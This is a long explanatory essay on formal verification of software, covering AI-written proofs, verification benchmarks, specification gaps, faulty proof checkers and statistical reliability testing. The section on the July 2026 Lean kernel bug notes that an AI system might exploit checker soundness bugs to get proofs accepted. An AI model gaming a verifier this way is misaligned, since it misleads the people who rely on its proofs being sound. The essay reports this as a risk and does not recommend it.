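Claude wrote its proofs in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly named Coq. They are about machine instructions for RISC-V, an open processor design, so nobody has to trust the compiler, as with the proof about seL4's binary code. OpenNET gives the total as about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions, or roughly 33 lines of proof per instruction. The headline figure in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) is also 180 million, but *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a billion. The lower figure fits better with the other numbers, because if each entry point has its own binary, 239 proofs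 of 600,000 lines come to about 143 million lines.

The seL4 team wrote about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year. At that pace, 180 million lines would take 18,000 person-years. The comparison is crude, because machine-written proofs may be much wordier than human ones, and Claude was proving a far weaker property than the seL4 team did. Even so, no organisation would have paid people to do this work by hand.

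According to OpenNET, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, some of them undetected for years, and prepared fixes for them. One, in the XML library libexpat, could make a program write past the end of a block of memory. Attempts at proof can find faults that fuzzing misses because a proof that a program never crashes has to cover every input, including the one that crashes it. If only one particular four-byte value triggers a fault, purely random inputs will contain it in the right place about once in 4.3 billion attempts. Real fuzzers do better because they use information about which parts of the program each input reaches to choose later inputs, but they can still miss such a value.

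Most of these proofs establish only weak properties, so a library that passed could still return the wrong data every time. Claude proved a stronger property for one component, showing that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a widely used compression format, conforms to the published standard.

The guarantees also don't cover inputs larger than those studied or parts of a library that the chosen tests never reach, and they depend on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Most desktop computers and servers have x86 processors, whose instructions are much harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented what the security company Zellic believes is the first published end-to-end proof about a 64-bit x86 Linux program that includes the standard C library. The team used frontier AI models guided by human experts.

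Google DeepMind followed in November 2026 with AlphaProof Code, which it used to prove a more demanding property than the absence of crashes. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that AlphaProof Code's agents wrote over three million lines of proof in the proof language Lean. The proofs verify the core cryptographic protections of Signal, an encrypted messaging app, down to the machine instructions. Verifying the instructions matters because a coding error can make a well-designed protocol insecure.

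The program that DeepMind verified was quite small. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) describes it as a harness, a test program that sets up one-to-one sessions and exchanges messages. The proofs don't cover all of libsignal, Signal's code library. EconoTimes also gives a higher figure for the length of the proofs, about 6.5 million lines.

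### Benchmarks for verified code

These projects show what AI systems can do when researchers choose the target and computing power is plentiful. Benchmarks, which set every system the same tasks, give a better idea of how often they succeed. CLEVER is a set of 161 problems in Lean, each of which requires the system to write a specification, write a program and prove that the program meets the specification. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on these problems. On the entries whose materials were consistent, Claude succeeded in 98.1% of cases when it carried out the whole process itself. When it had to prove programs correct against the benchmark's own specifications, it succeeded in 87.5% of the cases where the specification was correct. An agent that writes its own specification can choose a form that is convenient to prove, which may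 explain some of the difference.

CLEVER is now a poor measure of further progress. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited it with agents based on three different language models and judged 80 of the 161 reference specifications arguably wrong. The benchmark grades a system's specification by whether it is equivalent to the reference, so a system can lose marks for a correct specification when the reference is wrong.

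Stanford's *VeriBench* targets a related weakness. It asks an agent to translate a Python program into Lean, with guarantees that a computer can check. In one of the simplest tasks, the program adds two integers and comes with a test that 1 + 2 is 3. One agent might prove only that case, while another might prove general facts about addition. Lean would accept both files, so *VeriBench* also compares how much of the program's intended behavior each agent has proved.

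Success on short exercises is weak evidence of success on a whole repository, where thousands of functions depend on one another. Andrews and Zhang (2026) attempted a whole repository in *Formalizing CPython*. CPython runs almost all Python code and consists of hundreds of thousands of lines of C plus a large standard library. Andrews and Zhang had agents running Anthropic's Opus 5.5 translate its functions into Lean line by line. The agents tested each translation against CPython on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. A function counted only when an agent that had not written it agreed that the work was correct.

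By November 2026, 4,071 functions, or 16% of CPython, had passed, with 613,318 lines of Lean and 18,898 theorems and lemmas. The agents also produced 418 bug reports, of which about 55 describe ways ordinary Python code can crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. At the same rate, all of CPython would need about 3.8 million lines of Lean, which is not much by the standards of the Anthropic study. The rest may be harder, though. The agents had finished 35% of the built-in types but only 10% of the interpreter's core.

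The results for CPython are also less certain than those for seL4. The theorems are about the Lean copies, and the evidence that the copies match the C code comes from testing and an AI reviewer. The proofs can't reveal a fault that is in the C code but not in the copy, so finding it depends on the tests or the reviewer.

### What still resists proof

Lacking a specification is now often a bigger problem than the length of the proof. Python has a reference manual, but it leaves many odd cases unspecified, and in practice "Python" means whatever CPython does. Andrews and Zhang could prove things about how CPython behaves, but in those cases they had no independent standard to make the behaviour right or wrong.

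The same difficulty arose with Solidus, a verified compiler for the smart-contract language Solidity. Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* reports that AI systems wrote all of its code and that no human read any of it. But the compiler could not yet accept Solidity itself, partly because nobody had given the language a precise mathematical meaning. The team wrote its own definition and expects it to have gaps. CompCert needed a definition of C for the same reason, but this part of the work is more conspicuous now because the proofs take much less human effort.

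In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that specification and modelling have become the bottleneck. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells help with both, but the experience with CPython and Solidus supports their claim. They discuss an experiment in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Opus 5.5 translate one of the company's software toolkits into Lean and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but point out that finding them did not show that the toolkit was correct.

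Other difficulties remain even when the specification is clear. When several processor cores share memory, as they would in a multicore version of seL4, their steps can interleave in an enormous number of ways. Proofs about encryption generally have to assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for an attacker to solve, because nobody has proved that they are.

Some requirements have no mathematical form. An engineer can prove that a photo editor never crashes and that its "undo" command restores the previous image exactly. But nobody has a formula for whether its "enhance" command makes a photograph look better, so there is no precise claim to prove.

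## What a proof leaves open

A proof is about a mathematical model of a program, but the people who rely on the program need it to do a real job on a physical computer. So they also have to trust things that nobody has proved, called the trusted base. These include the specification, the assumptions about the machine and its surroundings, the proof checker and the tools around it, and any unproved code that runs alongside the proved part, all of which have gone wrong in practice.

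### Wrong specifications

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), a paper on security software that AI agents wrote, describes a wrong specification for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme meant to withstand attack by quantum computers. The agents' code packed two bits of a message into each number, which is right for the smallest of FrodoKEM's several sizes but wrong for the larger ones. All the proofs succeeded, and the code passed its tests for the smallest size. The mistake showed up only when the code failed tests with known answers for the larger sizes.

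A specification can also leave something out. IronFleet is a verified system that makes several computers act as a single reliable server. Networks sometimes deliver the same request twice, and IronFleet has code that ignores the second copy so that, for example, a customer doesn't pay the same bill twice. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they already knew the specification didn't cover duplicates and thought it didn't have to. But someone who built a payment system on IronFleet, knowing only that it was "verified", could easily assume that the proof covered them.

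### Empty specifications

At the extreme, a specification may require so little that a useless program meets it. A proof that the program meets the specification is then valid but establishes nothing useful. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, but its postcondition requires only that the result is not negative. A function that always returns 0 meets this postcondition, even though the answer for the list 5, 3, 7 should be 7.

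Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Verified but Vacuous* to introduce a study of code written by Claude Opus 4.7. They used an earlier method in which a language model writes a program in Dafny, the verifier checks it, and a compiler translates it into Python. They ran the method ten times on each of the 164 short programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved only basic things about them, such as that they stop. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to anything defined in the program's specification.

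The 1.9% figure probably makes the results look worse than they are, because a good postcondition needn't refer to a definition elsewhere. For a function that doubles x, the postcondition "the result is 2x" would fail this check. The 94.7% figure is harder to dismiss. It doesn't mean that Claude was cheating, since the example in the prompt had no postcondition either. The programs weren't bad either, as about 93% of all attempts passed the benchmark's basic tests. But "99.1% verified" is easy to misread as a claim that the programs give right answers.

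Vempaty and colleagues also tested a system of their own, which rejects any proof whose postconditions never refer to the specification. On two sets of Rust programming problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Poor specifications are an obvious possible cause, but faults in the translation to Rust or in the tests could account for some of the failures. A more direct check is to turn the postcondition into a program and test whether it rejects wrong answers. Of 1,316 programs that had complete proofs and passed their tests, only 535 also passed a set of checks that included this one.

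Contradictory assumptions are as bad as an empty postcondition, because anything follows from a contradiction. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), a paper on using AI to put mathematics into a form computers can check, describes a theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, functions used in optics. The formal statement seemed faithful to the original when translated back into ordinary mathematics, but a review of the proof found that two of its assumptions contradicted each other. The team now looks for such cases by replacing the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and checking whether the proof still goes through. If it does, the proof did not depend on the original conclusion.

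Some proofs also have deliberate gaps. In Verus, a verifier for Rust, a programmer can write "admit()" in place of a proof, and Verus will accept the statement without one. If a gap is meant to be permanent, *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) counts it as part of the library's trust base. A complete verification has to fill in all the other gaps.

### Testing verified software

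Several researchers have tried to break verified software by running it. Their results show what happens when the model of the machine is wrong, or when the proved code is only part of a program and the rest is unproved.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested 11 compilers, including CompCert. They built a tool, Csmith, that writes random C programs, each designed to have only one possible meaning under the C standard. Every program prints a number that depends on the final values of its variables. If the number changes with the compiler used, at least one compiler is wrong, and the majority is probably right, so the testers don't need to know the correct output in advance. Over three years, the team reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes turned a valid program into wrong code without any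 warning.

The first such bug in CompCert concerned a comparison between −1 and a value that is always 0 or 1. −1 is always smaller, but CompCert's code gave the opposite result. This bug and five like it were in the front end, which reads the C program and prepares it for translation. The proof didn't cover this part, so CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end.

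Two more bugs came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor. The instruction that reserves memory for a function has 16 bits for the amount, so it can't hold a number below −32,768. CompCert produced an instruction with −44,432, which the proof had not ruled out because the model didn't include this limit. The assembler, the program that turns instructions into binary code, rejected the result, so nobody ran a faulty program.

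Yang and colleagues spent about six CPU-years testing CompCert with Csmith and found no bugs in its middle end, the proved part that rearranges a program to make it faster. They had designed Csmith to look for middle-end bugs, and it had found them in all the other compilers they tested, so weak tests are unlikely to explain the result. The result is good evidence that the proof worked, at least for the kinds of program Csmith could write, which didn't include programs with floating-point numbers or recursion.

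Fonseca and colleagues studied IronFleet and two other verified systems, Verdi and Chapar, that spread a service over several computers. They read the code and specifications, and tested the systems with a fuzzer that lost, repeated and reordered network messages and made disk operations fail. They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unproved code linking the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi deleted its old backup before safely writing the new one |
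| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed duplicate requests |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the first row made servers crash or hang. Many came from false assumptions about the outside world. Chapar's algorithm, for example, assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates using UDP, which can lose or repeat messages. If an old update arrived twice, the second copy could overwrite a newer one. One Verdi bug appeared in a function generated from proved code. When a server more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up, this function ran out of memory for its nested calls and crashed. The proof didn't cover how much memory the function would need.

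None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement, although the team looked for such bugs for over eight months. In a year of bug reports for four unverified systems, the team found 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system. The comparison is loose, because the unverified systems were much larger and had far more users to report problems. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Jones (2017) objects that the fair comparison is with systems verified by other techniques, and asks which technique produces the most reliable software for a given amount of resources. The study wasn't designed to answer that, but it does show that the bugs were in the parts that nobody had proved or in the assumptions behind the proofs.

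The same pattern has appeared in code written by AI. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library, and proved in Lean that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, for files under a gigabyte. Two functions that copied their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, but lean-zip has further proofs about the compression method itself. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (April 2026), kirancodes reported an attempt to break lean-zip. The author removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent testing the code wouldn't give up early because it knew the code was verified. Claude ran about 106 million fuzz tests in 19 hours and found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

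It did find two other bugs. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which the agents had proved nothing about. A 156-byte file whose contents were listed as several exabytes long made the program try to reserve that much memory and crash. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If n is 2^64 − 1, the largest number that 64 bits can hold, the sum wraps round to 23, and the program then tries to read a vast amount of data into a 23-byte space. This is the same kind of fault as the undersized variable, and it was in every version of Lean up to that time. All the proofs about lean-zip had assumed that the runtime was correct.

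### Faulty checkers

A bug in a proof checker could be worse still, because the checker might accept a proof of something false. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof that appeared to refute the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) explains that Lean's kernel, the small checker at its core, accepted the proof. So did Nanoda, an independently written checker. Three days later, a user traced the problem to a bug in the kernel, which sometimes failed to check that a piece of data was of the right kind. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, submitted a fix the same day. Brossard used the bug to prove that 0 = 1, from which one can prove anything.

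An honest mistake would be very unlikely to trigger this bug, because exploiting it required a carefully engineered coincidence between two internal codes. But a malicious author could trigger it deliberately, and so might an AI system trying hard to get a proof accepted. De Moura expects more such cases, saying that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

Proofs can also go wrong when they rely on more than the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fault in the Lean function that extracts part of a string of text. If the part starts far beyond the end of the string, the function's logical definition gives an empty string, but its compiled code returned the whole string. Lean's native_decide option lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code. The company used it to prove that the same piece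 of text was both empty and not empty, and from that contradiction derived Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel was not at fault. Lean can list the assumptions behind any proof, and here the list would have warned anyone who checked it, because it included an extra assumption that put the compiler in the trusted base.

One of IronFleet's bugs was in its build tool, which ran the verifier on each file but stopped reading the report too early to detect whether the prover had crashed. After a crash, the tool would pass any program, even one that asserted something plainly false. IronFleet's own distribution included incompatible libraries that made the prover crash every time.

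### Who verifies the verifier?

If we can't trust a program without verifying it, and the verifier is also a program, we seem to need a second verifier to check the first, a third to check the second, and so on forever. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has used this regress to argue that no verification can be complete. The logic a verifier uses has a similar problem, because proving its axioms consistent requires further axioms.

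The regress rules out certainty, but each step need not be as doubtful as the one before. A checker stays the same size even if the proof is millions of lines long. People can read a small checker in full, write their own versions of it and use it on thousands of unrelated proofs. One well-tested checker can support confidence in any number of programs that nobody could test or read thoroughly.

A bug in the checker also does no harm unless it hides a mistake in the program, whereas one mistake is enough to make an ordinary program go wrong. Fonseca and colleagues point out that a proved component can violate its proved properties only if the program has a fault and the specification or verifier has another that happens to hide it. They suggest that this is why they found no protocol bugs.

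This argument is strongest when the two mistakes are unrelated, and much weaker if the proof's author is looking for bugs in the checker. The kernel bug of July 2026 also shows the limits of using a second checker, since Nanoda accepted the same false proof. A checker's good record with proofs by honest mathematicians is like a good test record under one operational profile, and it may not carry over when AI systems start submitting millions of proofs and trying again after every rejection. Proof still has a remedy that testing lacks, because anyone can run the fixed kernel on the old proofs and find out which still pass.

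### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, attacked verification on different grounds. They argued that a mathematical proof does little by itself to make people believe a theorem. Mathematicians come to believe it because colleagues read the proof, look for mistakes, restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other work. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem was accepted for 11 years before anyone noticed the flaw. In another case, an American and a Japanese team published contradictory results in topology, and neither could find the mistake in the other's proof. The Japanese team conceded only when a third group's proof agreed with the American result.

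They said program proofs would never go through this process, because such proofs are long, dull and unconnected to one another, and nobody would read them. People could only believe them "blindly, as a pure act of faith, or not at all". The paper was influential. According to a 2021 post on Computational Complexity, a blog on theoretical computer science, funding for program verification fell afterwards and students were discouraged from going into the field.

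The usual reply is that a machine can take over the search for mistakes. In an earlier version of the paper, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis rejected this idea because the human prover would still make mistakes that no community would ever examine. But a checker examines every step, however tedious. If the two topology teams had written their proofs in a form that a machine could check, it would have rejected at least one of them without a third group. De Millo and his co-authors also predicted that a machine would never return "VERIFIED" for any real-life program. Since then, seL4, CompCert and the 123 open-source libraries that Claude worked on have proved them wrong.

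Their other objections have held up better. They pointed out that a requirement starts as an informal idea, so the step from the idea to a formal specification must also be informal. No checker can examine that step, and the error in the FrodoKEM code arose there. They also said that a proof is only useful if the specification and the program have independent origins. When the same AI agent writes both, it can misread the requirement the same way in both, and the proof will still succeed.

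De Millo and colleagues also warned of a "Titanic effect", in which designers who are sure a system can't fail leave out the safeguards that would limit the damage if it did. They quoted the designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verified programs, who made no special provision for handling errors because verified programs shouldn't contain errors. The designers of Sizewell B took the opposite approach by including a hard-wired backup.

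So the social process has moved to the specification and the checker, which people still need to read even though nobody needs to read 600,000 lines of proof about a single program. Lean's users found the kernel bug, and it took them three days rather than 11 years.

### Fetzer's objection

In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility". He reasoned that one can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but that a program causes events in a physical machine, whose behavior no proof can guarantee.

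Fetzer's article caused an uproar. *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili et al., 1989), a letter from ten researchers, called it "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". The researchers said that verifiers had never promised an absolute guarantee about the hardware, and that Fetzer had ignored a large body of work on verifying compilers, operating systems and processors. Fetzer answered that Hoare and Dijkstra had promised something very close to such a guarantee. He added that compilers and processors in use are physical things too, so any verification of them depends on assumptions that experience might prove false.

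Fetzer was right on this last point. Engineers can prove that a processor's design carries out each instruction correctly, which removes one assumption from the trusted base. But a proof can't rule out that heat or a manufacturing defect has made the actual chip depart from its design.

In *Fetzer*, Ladkin (2019) offers a short refutation of the claim that no one can prove that a physical system meets a specification. Every real program on every real machine satisfies a logically true specification, such as "the machine either does something or doesn't", and the proof takes one step. So such a proof is possible, and Fetzer's mistake was to leave specifications out of his argument.

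This refutes the claim that nobody can prove anything about a running program. But it works only because the specification is empty, like those Vempaty and colleagues worried about. A useful specification has to forbid something, for instance the rods staying up when the temperature is too high. It is physically possible for the rods to stay up, so logic alone can't show that they won't. Ladkin accepts that proof is not enough, and that one must also check whether the specification is correct.

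A better answer, from Paulson's *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, is that Fetzer's argument would apply equally to physics. Newton proved theorems about a mathematical model of the planets, and nothing guarantees that the real planets will match the model. The theorems are still good enough to land people on the moon. Paulson thinks the argument works only against someone who believes verification makes testing unnecessary.

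### How much still rests on induction

The seL4 developers still test their kernel. Paulson, citing one of them, reports that they test code whose correctness the proof assumes, versions of the kernel that the proofs don't cover, performance and timing, and how the kernel works with other software. They also test proved code to confirm that it does what they intended, which in effect tests the specification.

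In this sense, confidence in any proved system rests on induction. We trust the processor because chips of the same design have behaved as expected, the checker because experts have read it and it has rarely been wrong, and the specification because people have reviewed it and tried it out. Turning this evidence into a probability takes further assumptions. But a proof greatly reduces how much we have to establish by induction. Without a proof, tests of the shutdown program would have to support a claim about every possible series of sensor readings, including combinations that no tester had thought of. A proof covers all those readings if a few components and assumptions are sound, so the tests only have to support claims about those.

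Some of these components are also widely used, so the evidence about them comes from far more experience than any one project could gather. But a fault in a shared component affects everyone who relies on it, as the bug in Lean's runtime did. Specifications usually aren't widely used. The one for the shutdown program may apply to a single plant, which makes it the part of the trusted base that most needs checking.

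Fonseca and colleagues built tests for only the trusted base, not the proved code. The tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. That figure overstates how well the tests would find unknown bugs, because they were designed after those 16 were found. But one of the methods should be useful for any verified program. It involves deleting statements or changing conditions in the program, then running the verifier again. If the changed program still passes, either the change was harmless or the specification is missing something.

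## How many failure-free tests a reliability claim needs

Testers would have to run a program in every possible way to establish that it is correct, as a proof can. Symons and Horner use a small example to show why this is impractical. A program of 1,000 lines with a two-way branch every ten lines has 100 branches. If these come one after another, the program has 2^100 paths, or about 1.3 × 10^30. At one path per second, running them all would take about 4 × 10^22 years, or 3 trillion times the age of the universe. A million computers that each ran a billion paths per second would still need 40 million years.

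Even then the tests could miss a fault, because many inputs can follow the same path. When two very high temperature readings wrap round to a low sum, the shutdown program takes the same path as it does for two low readings and leaves the rods up. This is the right action for low readings, so a tester who had tried the path only with those would have seen nothing wrong.

### Why sampling escapes the path count

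Testers don't need to run every path if they only want to show that the pfd is low. As with Dijkstra's multiplier, the number of possibilities doesn't matter. A program with a pfd of p has probability (1 − p)^n of passing all n tests drawn at random from its operational profile, whether it has ten paths or 2^100.

Nearly all paths remain untried, but an untried path adds to the pfd only in proportion to how often real inputs follow it. If faulty paths together account for 1% of real use, about one random test in 100 will follow one, even if no path comes up twice.

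Symons and Horner argue that testers who sample must still try every path, because conventional statistics applies only to errors that random variables can describe, and software errors don't always qualify. But when testers draw the inputs at random, the draw supplies the randomness. Whatever pattern the failure-causing inputs form, a random input will be one of them with probability p. Musa and Ackerman (1989) make the same point in *Quantifying Software Validation*, where they say that statistics lets testers sidestep the size and discontinuity of the input space. The objection is stronger when testers can't draw inputs as they occur in real use.

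### The zero-failure rule

For 95% confidence that a pfd is below p, a program with a pfd of p should have no more than a 5% chance of passing all n tests, so we solve

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3.0, so

n ≈ 3/p.

For 99% confidence, ln 0.01 is about −4.6, so n ≈ 4.6/p. The exact numbers are:

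| Claim: pfd below | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from the international safety standard IEC 61508 that contains the same multiples, 3 and 4.6.

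The shutdown program needs a pfd below 1 in 10,000, so it must pass about 30,000 simulated emergencies for 95% confidence or 46,000 for 99%. If each takes a minute to simulate, that is three weeks or a month of testing.

The 95% means that a program that doesn't meet the requirement has at most a 1 in 20 chance of passing. A program that passes doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of meeting the requirement, because that chance also depends on how likely the program was to meet it before the test.

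A program that is only just good enough will also usually fail the test. One with a pfd of 1 in 20,000, twice as good as the requirement, has only a 10% chance of passing 46,000 tests without a failure. To have a 95% chance, it would need a pfd of about 1 in 900,000.

Engineers have run tests of this kind on real reactor software. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a protection system with a required pfd of 1 in 1,000. This requirement was modest because the reactor had other defences, including a simple backup without software. The plan called for 5,000 simulated demands without a failure, slightly more than the 4,603 in the table. The software at Sizewell B had the same target, and according to Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *Letter to the Editor*, statistical testing eventually showed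 with high confidence that the software met the target.

The rule assumes that tests are independent and that p stays constant. Daniels and Tudor argue that these assumptions are usually unwarranted because programs keep state between runs. They imagine a program that adds 1 to a 16-bit counter each time it runs and fails when the counter wraps round to zero. It would pass 65,535 tests in a row and then be certain to fail the next one.

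The tests in this example are not a random sample, since each starts from the counter value that the last one left. If the testers had drawn the starting value at random too, each test would have had a 1 in 65,536 chance of failing, and the claim that the pfd is below 1 in 10,000 would have been true. *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin, 2022) replies similarly that the examples break the conditions of the model they are supposed to refute. But testers do have to take these conditions seriously. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier work in which small departures from independence significantly changed the results.

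### What one failure costs

Suppose the shutdown program fails one test and the testers simply carry on. A program with a pfd of p has at most one failure in n tests with probability

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1).

n must be about 4.7/p for this to be 5%, and about 6.6/p for 1%. So the shutdown program would now need about 47,000 tests in total for 95% confidence or 66,000 for 99%, with no further failures.

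No regulator is likely to license a shutdown program with a known fault, so the programmers have to repair it. The repaired program is strictly a new one that has passed no tests. Littlewood and Wright show that restarting the count of failure-free tests from zero is not always cautious. If the original program failed on its second demand, it is probably a poor program, and restarting ignores that evidence. If the regulator allows any number of fresh starts, even a bad program will eventually pass by luck.

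They propose keeping a running total instead. For a pfd of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence, they calculate that a program must handle 4,602 demands without a failure, or 6,635 in total with one failure. A program that fails on its 1,000th demand must then handle another 5,635 without failing, which is more than a fresh start would require. But one that fails on the last of the 4,602 needs only another 2,033.

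The running total doesn't allow for any improvement from the repair, because nobody knows how much the repaired fault contributed to the pfd. It also doesn't allow for the chance that the repair introduced a new and worse fault, and Littlewood and Wright accept that it isn't cautious enough on this point.

### What past success predicts

A plant's operators may be less interested in a bound on the pfd than in the chance that the program will work next time. To calculate that, we need a prior. The simplest treats every pfd from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the tests. After n clean tests, the chance of passing the next one is the average of 1 − p, with each p weighted by its chance of producing n successes:

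∫(1 − p)^(n + 1) dp / ∫(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1)/(n + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. After 30,000 clean tests, the chance that the shutdown program fails the next one is 1 in 30,002.

The same calculation gives the chance of surviving m more demands as (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 30,000 failure-free tests, the chance is about 97% for another 1,000 demands but only 50% for another 30,000.

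For a program that runs continuously, Littlewood and Strigini use a failure rate per hour in place of the pfd. If every rate was equally likely at the start and the program has run for t0 hours without failing, the chance that it survives a further t hours is

t0/(t0 + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a program has a 99% chance of surviving another 10 hours, 91% for 100 hours, 50% for 1,000 hours, and 0.1% for a million hours. In general, the odds are about even that a program will run without failure for as long again as it already has, so for even odds of surviving a billion hours, we would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing.

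Littlewood and Wright use predictions like these to improve their rule for what to do after a failure. They note that 99% confidence in a pfd below 1 in 1,000 leaves a 1% chance that it is higher, with no indication of how much higher. So they suggest requiring a given probability of surviving some number of future demands. A run of 4,602 clean demands gives a 99% chance of surviving the next 46. After one failure, the same prediction needs 9,229 demands in total. Even a program that failed on the last of its first 4,602 demands would have to handle another 4,627 without failing again, so a failure always makes the next test longer. They think a failure should have this effect, and recommend this version of the rule for safety-critical systems.

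Treating every pfd as equally likely is an assumption, and people who start with other priors will get other answers. Littlewood and Strigini accept that one can quibble about it, but say that no quibble will close a gap of several orders of magnitude. Assuming nothing doesn't avoid the problem either. Salako and Muhammad calculate the lowest chance of future success consistent with whatever an assessor assumes about the pfd. If the assessor assumes nothing, that chance is zero however many tests the program has passed, because someone could have been sure from the start that the program was terrible, and would put its passes down to luck.

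A proof or a good development record might justify a more favourable prior, but a claim of very high reliability would need an extremely favourable one. Littlewood and Strigini consider someone who wants even odds that a system will survive a million hours but will test it for only a thousand. That person essentially has to believe the system has those odds before testing begins.

### Ultra-high reliability

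For civil airliners, the usual requirement is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, even at that rate, a critical system would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft may have many such systems.

Butler and Finelli worked out how long it would take to test a system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour flight must be one in a billion. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours. If testers run several copies at once and stop at the first failure, the expected length of the test is:

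| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They add that fault-tolerant flight systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. A single failure is also weak evidence about the failure rate. By the zero-failure rule, 95% confidence would take 30 billion failure-free hours, or more than 340 years even with 10,000 copies.

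Systems that rarely receive inputs and can be tested quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second and the system receives one input a day in use, the million years of testing shrink to 1.3 years, or to 16 days with one input a month. Butler and Finelli doubt that this helps much in practice, because slow systems usually need longer for each input and testers also have to check every answer.

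If the plant calls on the shutdown program once a year, a pfd of 1 in 10,000 means one failure in 10,000 years, or about 88 million hours. Butler and Finelli define that as ultra-high reliability. Testers can still show it in a month, because each one-minute test represents a year of operation. They can't save time this way with a flight control program that reads its sensors ten times a second.

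Another idea is to run three versions of the program, written by separate teams, and use the majority output. If each version fails independently on one input in a million, two will fail together on only about 3 in a trillion. But someone has to show that the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version fails once in 10,000 hours, so if failures were independent, there would be about 3 joint failures in 100 million hours. If the true rate of joint failures were one in 100,000 hours, more than 300 times as high, a year of testing would still most likely reveal none. And in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict.

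### Reliability growth models

Testers normally repair faults as they find them, so a program should be better at the end of testing than at the beginning. A reliability growth model uses the times between failures to estimate how reliable the program has become and to predict how it will improve.

Musa and Ackerman's "basic" model assumes that every fault is equally likely to cause a failure, so each repair lowers the failure rate by the same amount. In their example, a system had failed 98 times in 11 hours of processor time. The model estimated that it would fail about 105 times in all if testing went on forever, which left about 7 failures to come. The failure rate had therefore fallen to roughly 7/105 of its initial value, from 13 an hour to just under 1. Such an estimate helps a manager decide when an ordinary product is ready to ship.

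However, some faults are more likely to cause failures than others. In *Software reliability*, Nagel and Skrivan (1982) ran programs repeatedly to estimate the failure rate of each fault. The rates varied so widely that, in their view, many popular models were invalid. They found that the logarithm of a program's failure rate fell in nearly a straight line as programmers corrected faults, so each repair divided the rate by about the same factor. *An experiment in software reliability*, a later NASA study of radar-tracking programs, found roughly the same pattern.

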